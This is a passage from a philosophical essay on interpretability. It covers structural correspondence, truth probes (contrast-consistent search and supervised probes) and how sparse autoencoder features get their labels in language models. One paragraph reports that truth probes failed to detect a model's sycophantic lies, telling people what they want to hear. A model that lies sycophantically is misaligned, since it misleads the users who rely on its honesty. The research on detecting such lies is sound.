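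If adding the same vector to the activations for different countries turns them into their capitals, that is evidence that the model uses a relation. Suppose that "France" is at (1, 1) in a two-dimensional activation space and "Paris" at (1, 3), while "Poland" is at (4, 2) and "Warsaw" at (4, 4). Adding (0, 2) turns either country into its capital because the two pairs have the same offset. If "Warsaw" were at (6, 3) instead, adding (0, 2) to "Poland" would not give "Warsaw". A lookup table stores each pair separately, so it wouldn't need the pairs to have anything in common.

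We can learn little from the offset about which country is which, though. If we state only that the vector leads from one state to another, ten country–capital pairs have 10! (3,628,800) automorphisms, because we can rearrange the pairs in any order. Merullo and colleagues identified Poland and Warsaw by converting the states into words. The label for the vector came from the questions they asked, and "the city most closely associated with" would fit many of the same examples as "the capital of".

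These experiments used models that are now several generations old, but *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) returned to country–capital arithmetic. It compared bare names with short phrases such as "She travelled to Athens". For the capitals of common countries, the arithmetic was slightly more accurate with the bare names.

Relations can also match across more distant subjects. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared words for states of water with temperatures in the language model Gemma 2. They measured how similar each change between water states, such as icy to boiling, was to every other such change, then checked whether the corresponding temperature changes had the same pattern of similarities. The correlation was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when they shuffled the labels. Corresponding changes had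 almost unrelated directions, so the match was in the overall arrangement. Each set of internal states therefore has a structural match in the other set, as well as in the world.

### Pushing a city off the map

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested whether models use the spatial arrangement that probes find. They gave GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of". They changed the activation for the city's name to move a probe's prediction closer to or further from the city's true coordinates, and let the model finish the sentence.

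Moving 80 steps closer raised the model's accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving 80 steps further away reduced it by almost 50 points, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that better spatial information could hardly help because the model was already close to its best performance.

That may be right, but a move towards the correct location ends when the probe's prediction is right, while a move away can continue until the activation is unlike anything the model normally produces. The model's performance might then collapse regardless of what the direction represented. Random changes of a similar size would have been a useful comparison, but Chen and colleagues report that control only for a separate test, in which they trained a classifier to name the country from the model's activations. Random noise made no difference in that test.

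In the classifier test, they also moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. Scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and scores for Japan and China fell, though not enough to change the final prediction. This effect is more specific, but it doesn't distinguish location from country membership. If the probe's direction is a weighted sum of country features, moving an activation along it would change those features and shift the country scores in the same way.

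### Sensitivity and success

Williams uses these studies to ask when a structural correspondence could make a text-only model's states represent things in the world. As with colour words, the match might be only a by-product of word statistics. So he follows Shea in requiring that the model exploit the correspondence, which involves two things.

The model's processing must be sensitive to the relation among its states. Williams takes the capital vector as tentative evidence of this sensitivity, especially if the model computes the offset between "France" and "Paris" and applies it to "Poland". He acknowledges that this goes beyond what Merullo and colleagues showed. They found that a vector they extracted worked elsewhere, but not that the model gets it by comparing a country with its capital. Sensitivity to one relation also doesn't imply sensitivity to others, such as distance or one region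 lying inside another.

The model's success must also depend on how well the relation matches something outside the model, so we cannot say which correspondence explains that success until we know the model's tasks.

Like the octopus, a text-only model takes in and produces only text. Williams argues that its tasks can still concern Poland, because we can describe what it does in more than one way. It predicts the next token, but it also answers questions about capitals.

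His example shows that these descriptions can conflict. Suppose Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news hasn't spread and nobody retrains the model. The model still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. It fails if its task is to name capitals correctly, but succeeds if its task is to predict the word people are most likely to write next, because most people still write "Warsaw".

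### Next tokens and human feedback

Williams chooses between the descriptions by looking at training history. Like Shea, he identifies a system's tasks by the outcomes that reinforced its behaviour. Frogs snap at any small black flying thing, but their task is to catch flies, because the nutrition from flies reinforced the snapping.

Language models begin by learning to predict the next token. Training compares each prediction with the token that follows in the text and adjusts the model to make that token more likely. True statements may be common in the text, but training doesn't check whether a statement is true. Williams concludes that the task of a model with only this training is to produce probable text.

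Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings guide further training. Raters may be told to prefer answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Because an answer's meaning affects its rating, Williams thinks these models can acquire the task of giving true answers. In the Poland example, "Warsaw" would then be a failure for them, but not for a model trained only to predict next tokens.

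The task doesn't determine which correspondence the model uses. When a prompt calls for the voice of someone who is bad at geography, a next-token model might still rely on accurate geography, starting from the real capital and adjusting its answer away from it. Or it could rely directly on how often country and city names occur together. Human feedback adds pressure towards states that match the world, but Williams doesn't claim that it guarantees them.

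### Geography against word statistics

Williams proposes an experiment to find out which correspondence a model exploits. Researchers would adjust the arrangement of states in one layer to match real relations between countries and capitals more closely and, separately, to match word statistics more closely. The two adjustments must differ, and he suggests cases where they probably would. "Australia" may occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja".

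| Model | Measure of success | Result favouring geography | Result favouring word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on next tokens | Probability given to the words that people actually write | A closer match to real capitals improves this more | A closer match to word statistics improves this more |
| Also trained on human feedback | True and appropriate answers | A closer match to real capitals improves these more | A closer match to word statistics improves these more |

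Weakening each match should have the opposite effect, and weakening the one that the model exploits should do more damage. Chen and colleagues partly tested this, but Williams identifies two shortcomings in their study. Chen and colleagues changed only the match with geography, so they had nothing to compare it with. They also counted true answers as successes, although their models were not trained on human feedback and so, on Williams's account, had the task of producing probable text.

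A result favouring geography would rule out some rival explanations more convincingly than others. How often two names occur together is a crude statistic, and a model that would do badly with it could rely on a better one, such as which city usually follows "the capital of Australia is". This text pattern matches the real capital except where most writers are wrong or out of date. The experiment can distinguish geography from a text pattern only where the two disagree, and the better the pattern, the fewer such cases there are. Cases like the imaginary move to Kraków would be especially useful, because even a very good summary of the training text would give the old answer.

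### Other conditions for content

Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposed three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises two of them: the pattern must carry information about the property and must be able to misrepresent it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes the remaining criterion, that the system uses this information to perform a given task.

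*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the criteria to a network that checks whether two faces show the same expression. One internal variable normally indicates whether the expressions match, and the network's correct output depends on it. If the variable indicates a match when the expressions differ, it misrepresents them, and this helps explain the network's wrong answer.

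Chen and colleagues' study arguably comes close to meeting all three criteria for location. A probe can decode location, disrupting it makes the model's answers worse, and the activation for Tokyo can be moved towards that for Buenos Aires. But word statistics carry much of the same information, so they could also meet the criteria. Harding is also willing to stipulate the task, while Williams wants to find it in the model's history. Stipulating the task makes experiments easier to run, but a researcher who stipulates "name the capital" has already decided to judge the model's answers by whether they are true.

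*Representation in large language models* objects that tying representation to particular tasks makes explanations less general. It also rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, because calling something a representation or a misrepresentation doesn't by itself explain success or failure.

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely more on causes and history than on structure. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and argue that only referential grounding, which connects a representation with things in the world, can explain how a model's states are about anything. The other four kinds link a representation to other words, sensory states, other speakers or a body of knowledge, which leaves unexplained how those things get their own meaning. A state is referentially grounded if it carries information about something and a history of selection or learning gave it the function of doing so. They argue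 that text-only models can meet these conditions because human writers have dealt with the world and because human feedback can select for accurate answers.

They also argue that adding pictures and sounds wouldn't be enough. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its states for words would have rich links to its states for sights and movements, but it would still have no direct access to what people saw. This is a good reason not to treat the restriction to text as the whole problem. The restriction still matters in practice because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in a blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, models have since become more multimodal and more of them work within systems that use tools.

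Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models could be just as successful without referential grounding. Williams's experiment can test that possibility in a particular case, which is an advantage of his approach. A history of selection for true answers doesn't show which internal correspondence makes the answers true.

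### Does training history settle the task?

Williams's contrast between next-token training and human feedback is less sharp than it seems. He points out that next-token training doesn't penalize a likely sentence for being false. But human feedback doesn't either when the raters share the mistake. In the Poland example, raters who haven't heard that the capital has moved would prefer "Warsaw" to "Kraków", and a network trained on their preferences would learn to give the same answer. So one could say that feedback reinforces answers people approve of, and that truth only correlates with approval.

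Williams could answer that raters prefer "Warsaw" because Warsaw has been the capital, so the truth helps to explain why training on their preferences reinforced that answer. The nutritional value of flies explains the frog's behaviour in the same way. But people write "Warsaw" for the same reason that raters prefer it, so the truth also helps to explain why next-token training reinforced it. Both kinds of training can make truth part of the task if indirect explanations count, but it's doubtful that either can if they don't.

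A rater can look up an answer and reject a common misconception, while next-token training would reinforce the misconception in contexts where people usually repeat it. Human feedback is therefore better evidence than next-token training that a model has the task of giving true answers, though the difference seems to be only one of degree.

Besides training, Shea counts a system's own survival as relevant history. If a company tests several next-token models and keeps the one that names the most capitals correctly, that model is still in use because its answers were true, even though the company hasn't changed any of its weights. Shea also allows a designer's purpose to set a task, as with the toy car in the maze. In either case, a model could have the task of giving true answers without any training on human feedback.

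Finally, we may learn little about one part of a model from the history of the whole. Suppose human feedback makes a model more polite but never affects how it names capitals. On Williams's account, the model may now have the task of giving true answers, so we would have to judge the capital vector by a new standard even though neither the vector nor the way the model uses it has changed. It seems more sensible to ask what training reinforced in that mechanism. To choose between labelling the vector "the capital of" and "the city people usually call the capital of", researchers would need to know whether feedback ever corrected the model's answers about capitals and whether those corrections changed the vector.

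## A direction for truth found from the logic of negation

To label a direction "latitude", researchers need a list of places whose latitudes they know, but nobody has a similar list of what a language model believes or wants. Some researchers have therefore tried to find beliefs and wants without such a list, by writing down how a concept behaves and searching a network for something that behaves the same way. If this worked, they could label a direction from structure alone.

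### Electrons, charge and truth

In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed that we can define a theory's new terms by the place they occupy in the theory. In a 2023 post on behalf of a team of six, Kaarel Hänni illustrates the method with a toy theory in which electrons have charge, things with charge tickle you, and electrons cause lightning. We replace the new terms, "electron" and "charge", with the blanks X and Y. The theory becomes the claim that there are properties X and Y such that whatever has X has Y, whatever has Y tickles you, and whatever has X causes lightning. "Electron" then means whatever fills the blank X. If nothing fits perfectly, we choose the meanings that make the sentences wrong least often.

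Hänni sees two problems. It isn't clear which meanings we may choose from, and some convoluted meaning will probably always fit very well, much as Newman's invented relations did. The post proposes searching only among the features a network has learned, since a network trained to do something useful should have learned mostly sensible ones.

The old words in a theory also limit the choice. "Tickle" and "lightning" keep their ordinary meanings, so whatever fills Y must have something to do with actual tickling. Hänni's theory of truth is much less constrained, because its only old word is "negation". It states that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and that one of the two is clearly true.

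There is still some reason to expect the search to work. Hänni argues that if a few relations are enough to pick out one feature from everything a network has learned, the concept must be very natural for that network. A probe that needs many labelled examples is weaker evidence that the concept is natural.

### Two rules for a probe

The post builds on contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They ran each yes–no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", through a language model twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The most obvious difference between the two activations comes from the final word. They removed this difference by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No". The two groups then have the same average,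 so no linear probe can give every "Yes" version a higher output than every "No" version.

They then trained a linear probe to convert each activation into a probability that the statement is true. Call this p₊ for the "Yes" version and p₋ for the "No" version. They didn't give the probe any correct answers. Training only reduced the average, over all the questions, of

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

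The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could make the first term zero by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises a pair unless one of its probabilities is close to zero.

| Outputs for "Are cats mammals?" | p₊ | p₋ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and consistent | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |
| The same outputs swapped | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |
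| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both answers probably true | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

The probe in the second row classifies "cats are mammals" as false, but its loss is the same as in the first row. Negation has an automorphism that swaps true and false, so the trained probe sorts statements into two groups without showing which group contains the true ones. Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy, so in effect they used the correct answers to label the groups.

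In an appendix, they explain how to tell which group is true and which is false without labelled answers. If two statements fall into different groups, exactly one of them is true, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The group that contains this joined statement is therefore the false one. This assumes we already know that "and" means "and", because all the rules for combining statements still hold if we swap true with false and "and" with "or".

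Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (corrected for any bias towards one option) and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Prompts starting with correct answers had similar effects, so the drop may be due to the length of the introduction rather than its falsehoods. The result therefore doesn't clearly show that the model represented correct answers while giving wrong ones.

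### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes–no property of the questions obeys the two rules set by Burns and colleagues, who had expected few features other than truth to obey them.

A probe can minimise the loss by tracking any property of the questions, such as having an even number of letters. For questions with the property, it outputs 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version, and for all other questions it does the reverse. The two outputs always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible. For n questions, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which answer in each pair counts as true, and each gives zero loss.

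A second theorem covers probes that don't fit perfectly. If we replace each of a probe's outputs p with 1 − p for any set of questions, the loss stays the same, provided that its second term treats outputs near one in the same way as outputs near zero. (The original term didn't, and Farquhar and colleagues corrected it.) So someone can turn any probe into one that gives whatever answers they like, with the same loss.

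The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore planted irrelevant properties in the questions. In one experiment, they asked the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes could usually tell positive reviews from negative ones without these words, but adding the words reduced their accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly. A probe that labels every "Shed" review positive and every "Banana" review negative satisfies both rules.

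Farquhar and colleagues also added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. They acknowledge that even "Alice's opinion" may be the wrong label. The probe could be detecting only whether the word for her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt.

In a subtler experiment, the model had to identify the topic of a text. The prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company, but didn't state her answer for that text. Nearly half the probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. The probes all had the same training data and differed only in their starting weights.

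The planted properties had less effect on a model tuned to follow instructions, where the probes picked up Alice's opinion only after it was repeated several times. A probe trained on correct answers worked well in all the experiments, so the models still contained information about which answers were correct, but the search found a more prominent property.

The two rules probably contributed little even when the method succeeded. Burns and colleagues reached 70.1% accuracy with a simpler method that uses neither rule. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Burns and colleagues saw this result as a sign that truth is prominent in the models. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods usually give the same answers, and concluded that the logic contributes little to the results. As *Cluster-norm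 for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out, the original method removes the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", and relies on the next most prominent one being knowledge.

### Utility and the letters in a city's name

Hänni suggests searching for a model's preferences in the same way, by looking for a feature that ranks lotteries (gambles with known chances) in a way that obeys John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for preferences. One axiom is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If someone's preferences obey all the axioms, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

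The post concedes that the expectation of any quantity would pass. Suppose the outcomes are a trip to Rome that costs £600 and a trip to Lisbon that costs £400. A lottery with an equal chance of each has an expected cost of £500, and the expected number of letters in the city's name is five. Ranking by expected cost puts Rome first, the lottery second and Lisbon last. Ranking by expected letters gives the opposite order. Both rankings obey every axiom, even though a model might have no preference for expensive trips or long names.

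The axioms are more useful for studying people because we apply them to people's choices. As Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, decision theorists start from an agent's preferences and work back to beliefs and desires. The number of letters can be someone's utility only if that person chooses trips by counting letters. Searching inside a network for anything that obeys the axioms leaves out this connection with choice. In Chalmers's rough version of the missing condition, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true.

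Hänni suggests prompting or fine-tuning the model to make its preferences more prominent, which may help the search find them. But the search would then be selecting the feature for its prominence, as it did with "Banana" and "Shed", and the axioms would do little to confirm the label.

### Would more logic help?

Negation connects the two versions of a single question, while conjunction can connect different questions. For the statements "Paris is in France", "Proust was French", and the two joined by "and", there are eight ways to assign truth values if the only rule is that each statement and its negation have opposite values. Adding the rule for "and" leaves four, because the truth values of the first two statements determine that of the third. Hänni proposes adding further rules of inference and the axioms of probability.

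These four assignments will remain however many rules of logic we add, because logic doesn't determine whether Paris is in France or whether Proust was French. Each assignment describes a way the world could have been. Twenty logically independent statements have 2²⁰ assignments, about a million, and adding compound statements doesn't change that number. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point by noting that the property of being true at a particular possible world is perfectly coherent whichever world we pick.

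More rules can still exclude some rivals, such as another of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, being believed by most Westerners. If 60% of people believe one statement and 60% believe another, as few as 20% may believe both, so "most people believe it" can break the rule for "and". However, if everyone is consistent and has an opinion on everything, the share of people who believe a statement obeys all the axioms of probability. A search for probabilities could find that share, and researchers could mistake it for the model's own confidence.

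Farquhar and colleagues expect a similar problem with any consistency rule. A model would predict internet text better if it represented what different political groups, superstitious people or famous individuals believe. If those people are reasonably consistent, the features for their beliefs will be too. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be many such features. Collin Burns had suggested that there might be few, in which case researchers could list them and find the one for the model's own beliefs.

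A few labelled facts might be enough to choose among many candidates. If 1,000 features obeyed all the rules, ten statements with known truth values could pick out one, provided that each statement ruled out half of the remaining features. Hänni considers adding examples such as "2 + 2 = 4". However, the examples would then supply part of the label. They also couldn't separate truth from what well-informed people believe, because well-informed people would have chosen the examples.

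### What else a belief needs

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

1. Accuracy: it is mostly right about things we expect the model to know.
2. Coherence: it respects logic, and rewording a statement doesn't change it.
3. Uniformity: we can read it in the same way whatever the subject.
4. Use: the model relies on it, as it would on a belief, to decide what to write.

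Contrast-consistent search tests only a small part of coherence. Requiring accuracy would exclude "Banana" and most imaginary worlds, because we would compare the state with facts. But we can test accuracy only on settled facts, where we can't distinguish "true" from "accepted by scientists" or "easy to verify online". Requiring uniformity excludes less than it seems to. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this requirement mainly because a uniform representation would be useful to us, and they accept that a model might track the truth in a more piecemeal way.

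Testing how the model uses a feature has the best chance of separating the remaining rival labels. Suppose someone is going out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, this suggests it was relying on that state as a belief. A feature for Alice's opinion should affect what the model writes as Alice, but have much less effect on the model's own advice.

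The test is harder to apply to belief than to grammatical number, where we know how the verb should change. A change in belief has no standard effect on the output, because accurate beliefs help both a liar and an honest speaker but lead them to say different things. We therefore have to know something about the model's goal to know how its output should change.

### Probes trained on true and false statements

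Supervised truth probes avoid some of these problems because researchers train them on statements already marked true or false. A probe may still have learned something other than what the researchers meant by "true", and testing it on new kinds of statement is a good way to check.

An early probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did badly on this test. Herrmann and Levinstein report that it was over 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate once they added negated statements, such as "Penguins cannot fly". Its accuracy fell even when they included some negated statements in the training data.

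*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that the failure depends on the layer. It measures success by the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every false statement scores above every true one. Probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect on similar facts from the fourth layer onwards, but on negated facts they scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10 and did well only in the middle layers.

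The early direction may track whether the words in a statement belong together, which would explain the score of 0. "Paris" and "France" belong together, so "Paris is in France", which is true, would get a high value. "Paris is not in France" would also get a high value, although it is false, and "Paris is not in Japan" would get a low value, although it is true. The direction would therefore classify every plain statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. For the early layers, "the words belong together" is a better label than "true", even though both fit the original data equally well.

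Researchers disagree about how well probes trained on one subject work on others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on different tasks in three small models. Probes for factual recall worked on one another's questions, but most pairs of probes had quite different directions. The paper calls directions nearly orthogonal when their cosine similarity is below 0.5, a generous threshold that includes any angle above 60 degrees. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that only some models have a consistent truth direction, and that having one is closely related to a model's capability.

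*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model tells people what they want to hear. A probe trained on another kind of lying scored 0.28 on the ordinary types of truth, well below chance. A single probe trained on every domain did well on all of them, which shows that a general truth direction exists.

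A probe may find one direction that separates true statements from false ones even if the model has no single representation of truth. Suppose that true statements about cities have the activation (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), while true statements about plants have (0, 1) and false ones (0, −1). A probe trained only on cities uses the direction (1, 0) and gives 0 for every statement about plants. A probe trained on both can use (1, 1), which gives 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, even though this model stores the two kinds of truth separately. Researchers would have to intervene on the model to find out whether the model itself combines them.

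Other tests suggest that probes often rely on something that only resembles truth. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reworded statements without changing their meaning, and concluded that the difference between true and false statements in a model's activations depends on their superficial resemblance to text the model has seen before. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) included statements that were neither true nor false. Probes trained to recognise only true and false often confidently classified these statements as one or the other, while probes with a third category did substantially better.

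A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing. *Representation in large language models* argues that we have strong evidence of absence only if every probe we try fails. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe trained in one kind of context failed, but a probe trained on a mixture of contexts scored a perfect 1.000 on the same activations. If a model always answers truthfully in the training data, "true" and "what the model is about to say" are equally good labels for whatever the probe finds. To tell them apart, we need examples in which the model says something we know is false.

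## Labels for the features of sparse autoencoders

Researchers label the features of a sparse autoencoder only after training, so they don't have to decide beforehand which concept they want, as they do when they search for a truth direction.

### Thirty-four million features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Each autoencoder's encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, one for each feature. Each number is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, with any negative result replaced by zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each number by its feature's direction and adding the results to a constant vector.

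If x is the original activation, x̂ is the rebuilt one, fᵢ is the number for feature i, and every direction has length one, training reduces the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. The second pushes most of the numbers to zero by penalising the use of features, and λ sets the size of this penalty.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations. Up to 35% of the variation may be missing from the features, so even a perfect label for every feature would leave part of the model's activity unlabelled. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million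 tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

For one feature in the largest autoencoder, the inputs with the highest values were nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Inputs with lower values included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the description "Golden Gate Bridge" fitted about 1,000 inputs on which the feature was active. Claude 3 Opus rated the description a good fit for all the inputs with high values. The feature was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. Anthropic reports that it was active on discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek as well.

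This is good evidence for the label when the feature's value is high, but lower values are more of a problem. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that when the feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. Someone who labelled the feature from all the inputs that activate it, not only the top ones, might have chosen "landmarks and bridges". Templeton and colleagues picked this feature because it was easy to interpret, and they don't claim that it is typical.

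Researchers can also label a feature by amplifying it and observing the effects. When Anthropic fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude kept bringing conversations back to the bridge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) quotes Claude's answer to a question about its physical form, which began "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and suspension cables.

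The answer fits the label "Golden Gate Bridge" much better than "San Francisco" or "famous landmarks", since we would expect more varied answers from a feature with either of those labels. But the experiment set the feature to ten times its maximum, far outside its normal range, so it shows what the feature can make the model write. We would need smaller changes to find out what the feature does when somebody mentions a bridge in passing.

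### What one direction can represent

Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge feature has values of 0, 2, 5 and 9 on four passages. As with the three hills, many other domains share this order. The values also have a zero point and ratios, as lengths and prices do. The autoencoder's other features also have values from zero upwards, so a structural theory that considered each feature alone would give them all the same contents.

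Beckmann and Queloz point out that a feature's value often doesn't measure anything in the world. For example, a bridge can't be more or less the Golden Gate Bridge in the way that a room can be more or less noisy. They suggest that when a feature represents an individual thing, its value reflects how relevant the input makes that thing to predicting the next token. That seems plausible, but a feature for the Eiffel Tower would have the same kind of scale.

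In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) also argue that a direction alone doesn't specify a concept. They treat a concept as a set of examples, because researchers label features from examples. They then ask how well the set that activates a feature matches a set that people have a name for.

Matching labels to features can give different results depending on whether we start from the label or the feature. In one illustration, three features are active on every picture of a tiger, but one of them is also active on every picture of a car. If we look for features that cover "tiger", this one is among them, but if we look for a label for this feature, we get "tiger or car".

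They also prove when a single feature can separate a concept from everything else. Suppose a network places cold, warm and hot days at 1, 2 and 3 along a line. A feature is active on one side of a threshold, so no single feature can pick out only the warm days. Two features can do it together if one is active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5.

Labels for sparse autoencoder features, like those for place cells, rest on correlations with inputs. Each feature gets its label from the names those inputs already have. A label based on structure would have to come from relations among many features.

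### Hierarchies among features

The choice of relations matters, because Newman's construction can make arbitrary relations fit any domain. Better candidates are which features are active together and the angles between feature directions. For instance, some features are active only when a broader one is.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on two text embedding models. In the largest autoencoder for one of them, Google's Gemini Embedding 2, they found 114,762 pairs of a broader and a narrower feature. Some pairs form chains, such as food, potatoes and hash browns, or music, jazz and John Coltrane.

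The two chains have the same shape, so we can't tell from the shape which is about food. Suppose that "food" and "music" each have three narrower features, with nothing below them. We can swap the two families, and we can arrange the three features within each family in six ways, so the hierarchy has 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 automorphisms. If "food" had four narrower features instead of three, we could tell the families apart by their size and could no longer swap them, even though the number of automorphisms would rise to 24 × 6 = 144.

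Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for hierarchies in four language models without using autoencoders. In one example, Osaka is in Japan, which is in Eastern Asia. For each level, they fitted a linear map from the model's state for the narrower item to its state for the broader one, then used the map to calculate a direction for each broader item, such as "part of Japan". For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa.

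They also tried to change the model's answers. Given "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France from the activation for "Paris" and added the one for Germany. The intervention succeeded if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, on items that the model already classified correctly when asked.

| Subject | Correct broader item | Successful interventions |
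|---|---|---|
| Places | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% |
| People | 89% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% |

The interventions are reasonable evidence that the model uses these directions. But Sakata and colleagues' main finding makes structural labels harder to defend. The hierarchies for different subjects occupy different parts of activation space, yet their structures are highly similar. If the hierarchy for organisms closely resembles the one for places, a hierarchy's shape is weak evidence of which of the two it represents. Sakata and colleagues knew which hierarchy was which because they had calculated every direction from a name.

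A complete hierarchy would be easier to identify. The hierarchy of places has levels of 5, 22, 263 and nearly 28,000 items, while the hierarchy of organisms has levels of 6, 87 and 461, so we could tell the full hierarchies apart. But Tokyo and Osaka would still have equivalent positions, since both are cities in Japan with nothing below them. We would need other relations, such as distances on a map, to distinguish them.

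### Comparing sets of active features

Several hundred features can be active at once, so another approach is to compare whole sets of active features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) measured the similarity of two words by dividing the number of features active for both by the number active for at least one. If "robin" activates 40 features and "penguin" activates 50, with 30 in common, then 60 are active for at least one, and the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5.

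They compared these similarities with data from classic psychology experiments in which people rated how typical items are of a category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. The feature sets roughly reproduced the human categories, but no better than the model's raw activations did. Within categories, the similarities were almost unrelated to people's typicality ratings.

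This is a disappointing result for structural labels. Features are supposed to be easier to understand than raw activations, and many are when we look at them individually. But a match at the level of "bird" wouldn't help us choose between "robin" and "penguin".

In a second experiment, Bolik and colleagues gave models sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", and recorded which features were active on the noun. Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the original features. This is unexpected because a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one would expect the original features to stay active and some new ones to become active too.

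The model hadn't necessarily lost the information. In the middle layers, about 60% of the features that switched off had been active in an earlier layer, so the model may already have used them. Their values on the noun had also usually fallen only to around the threshold for being active. Still, if a feature's neighbours change when the shovel is yellow, a label based on those neighbours has to specify the context.

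### Different features from the same data

All these relations depend on which features the autoencoder happens to find. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the two autoencoders' features one-to-one to maximize the similarity between matched features.

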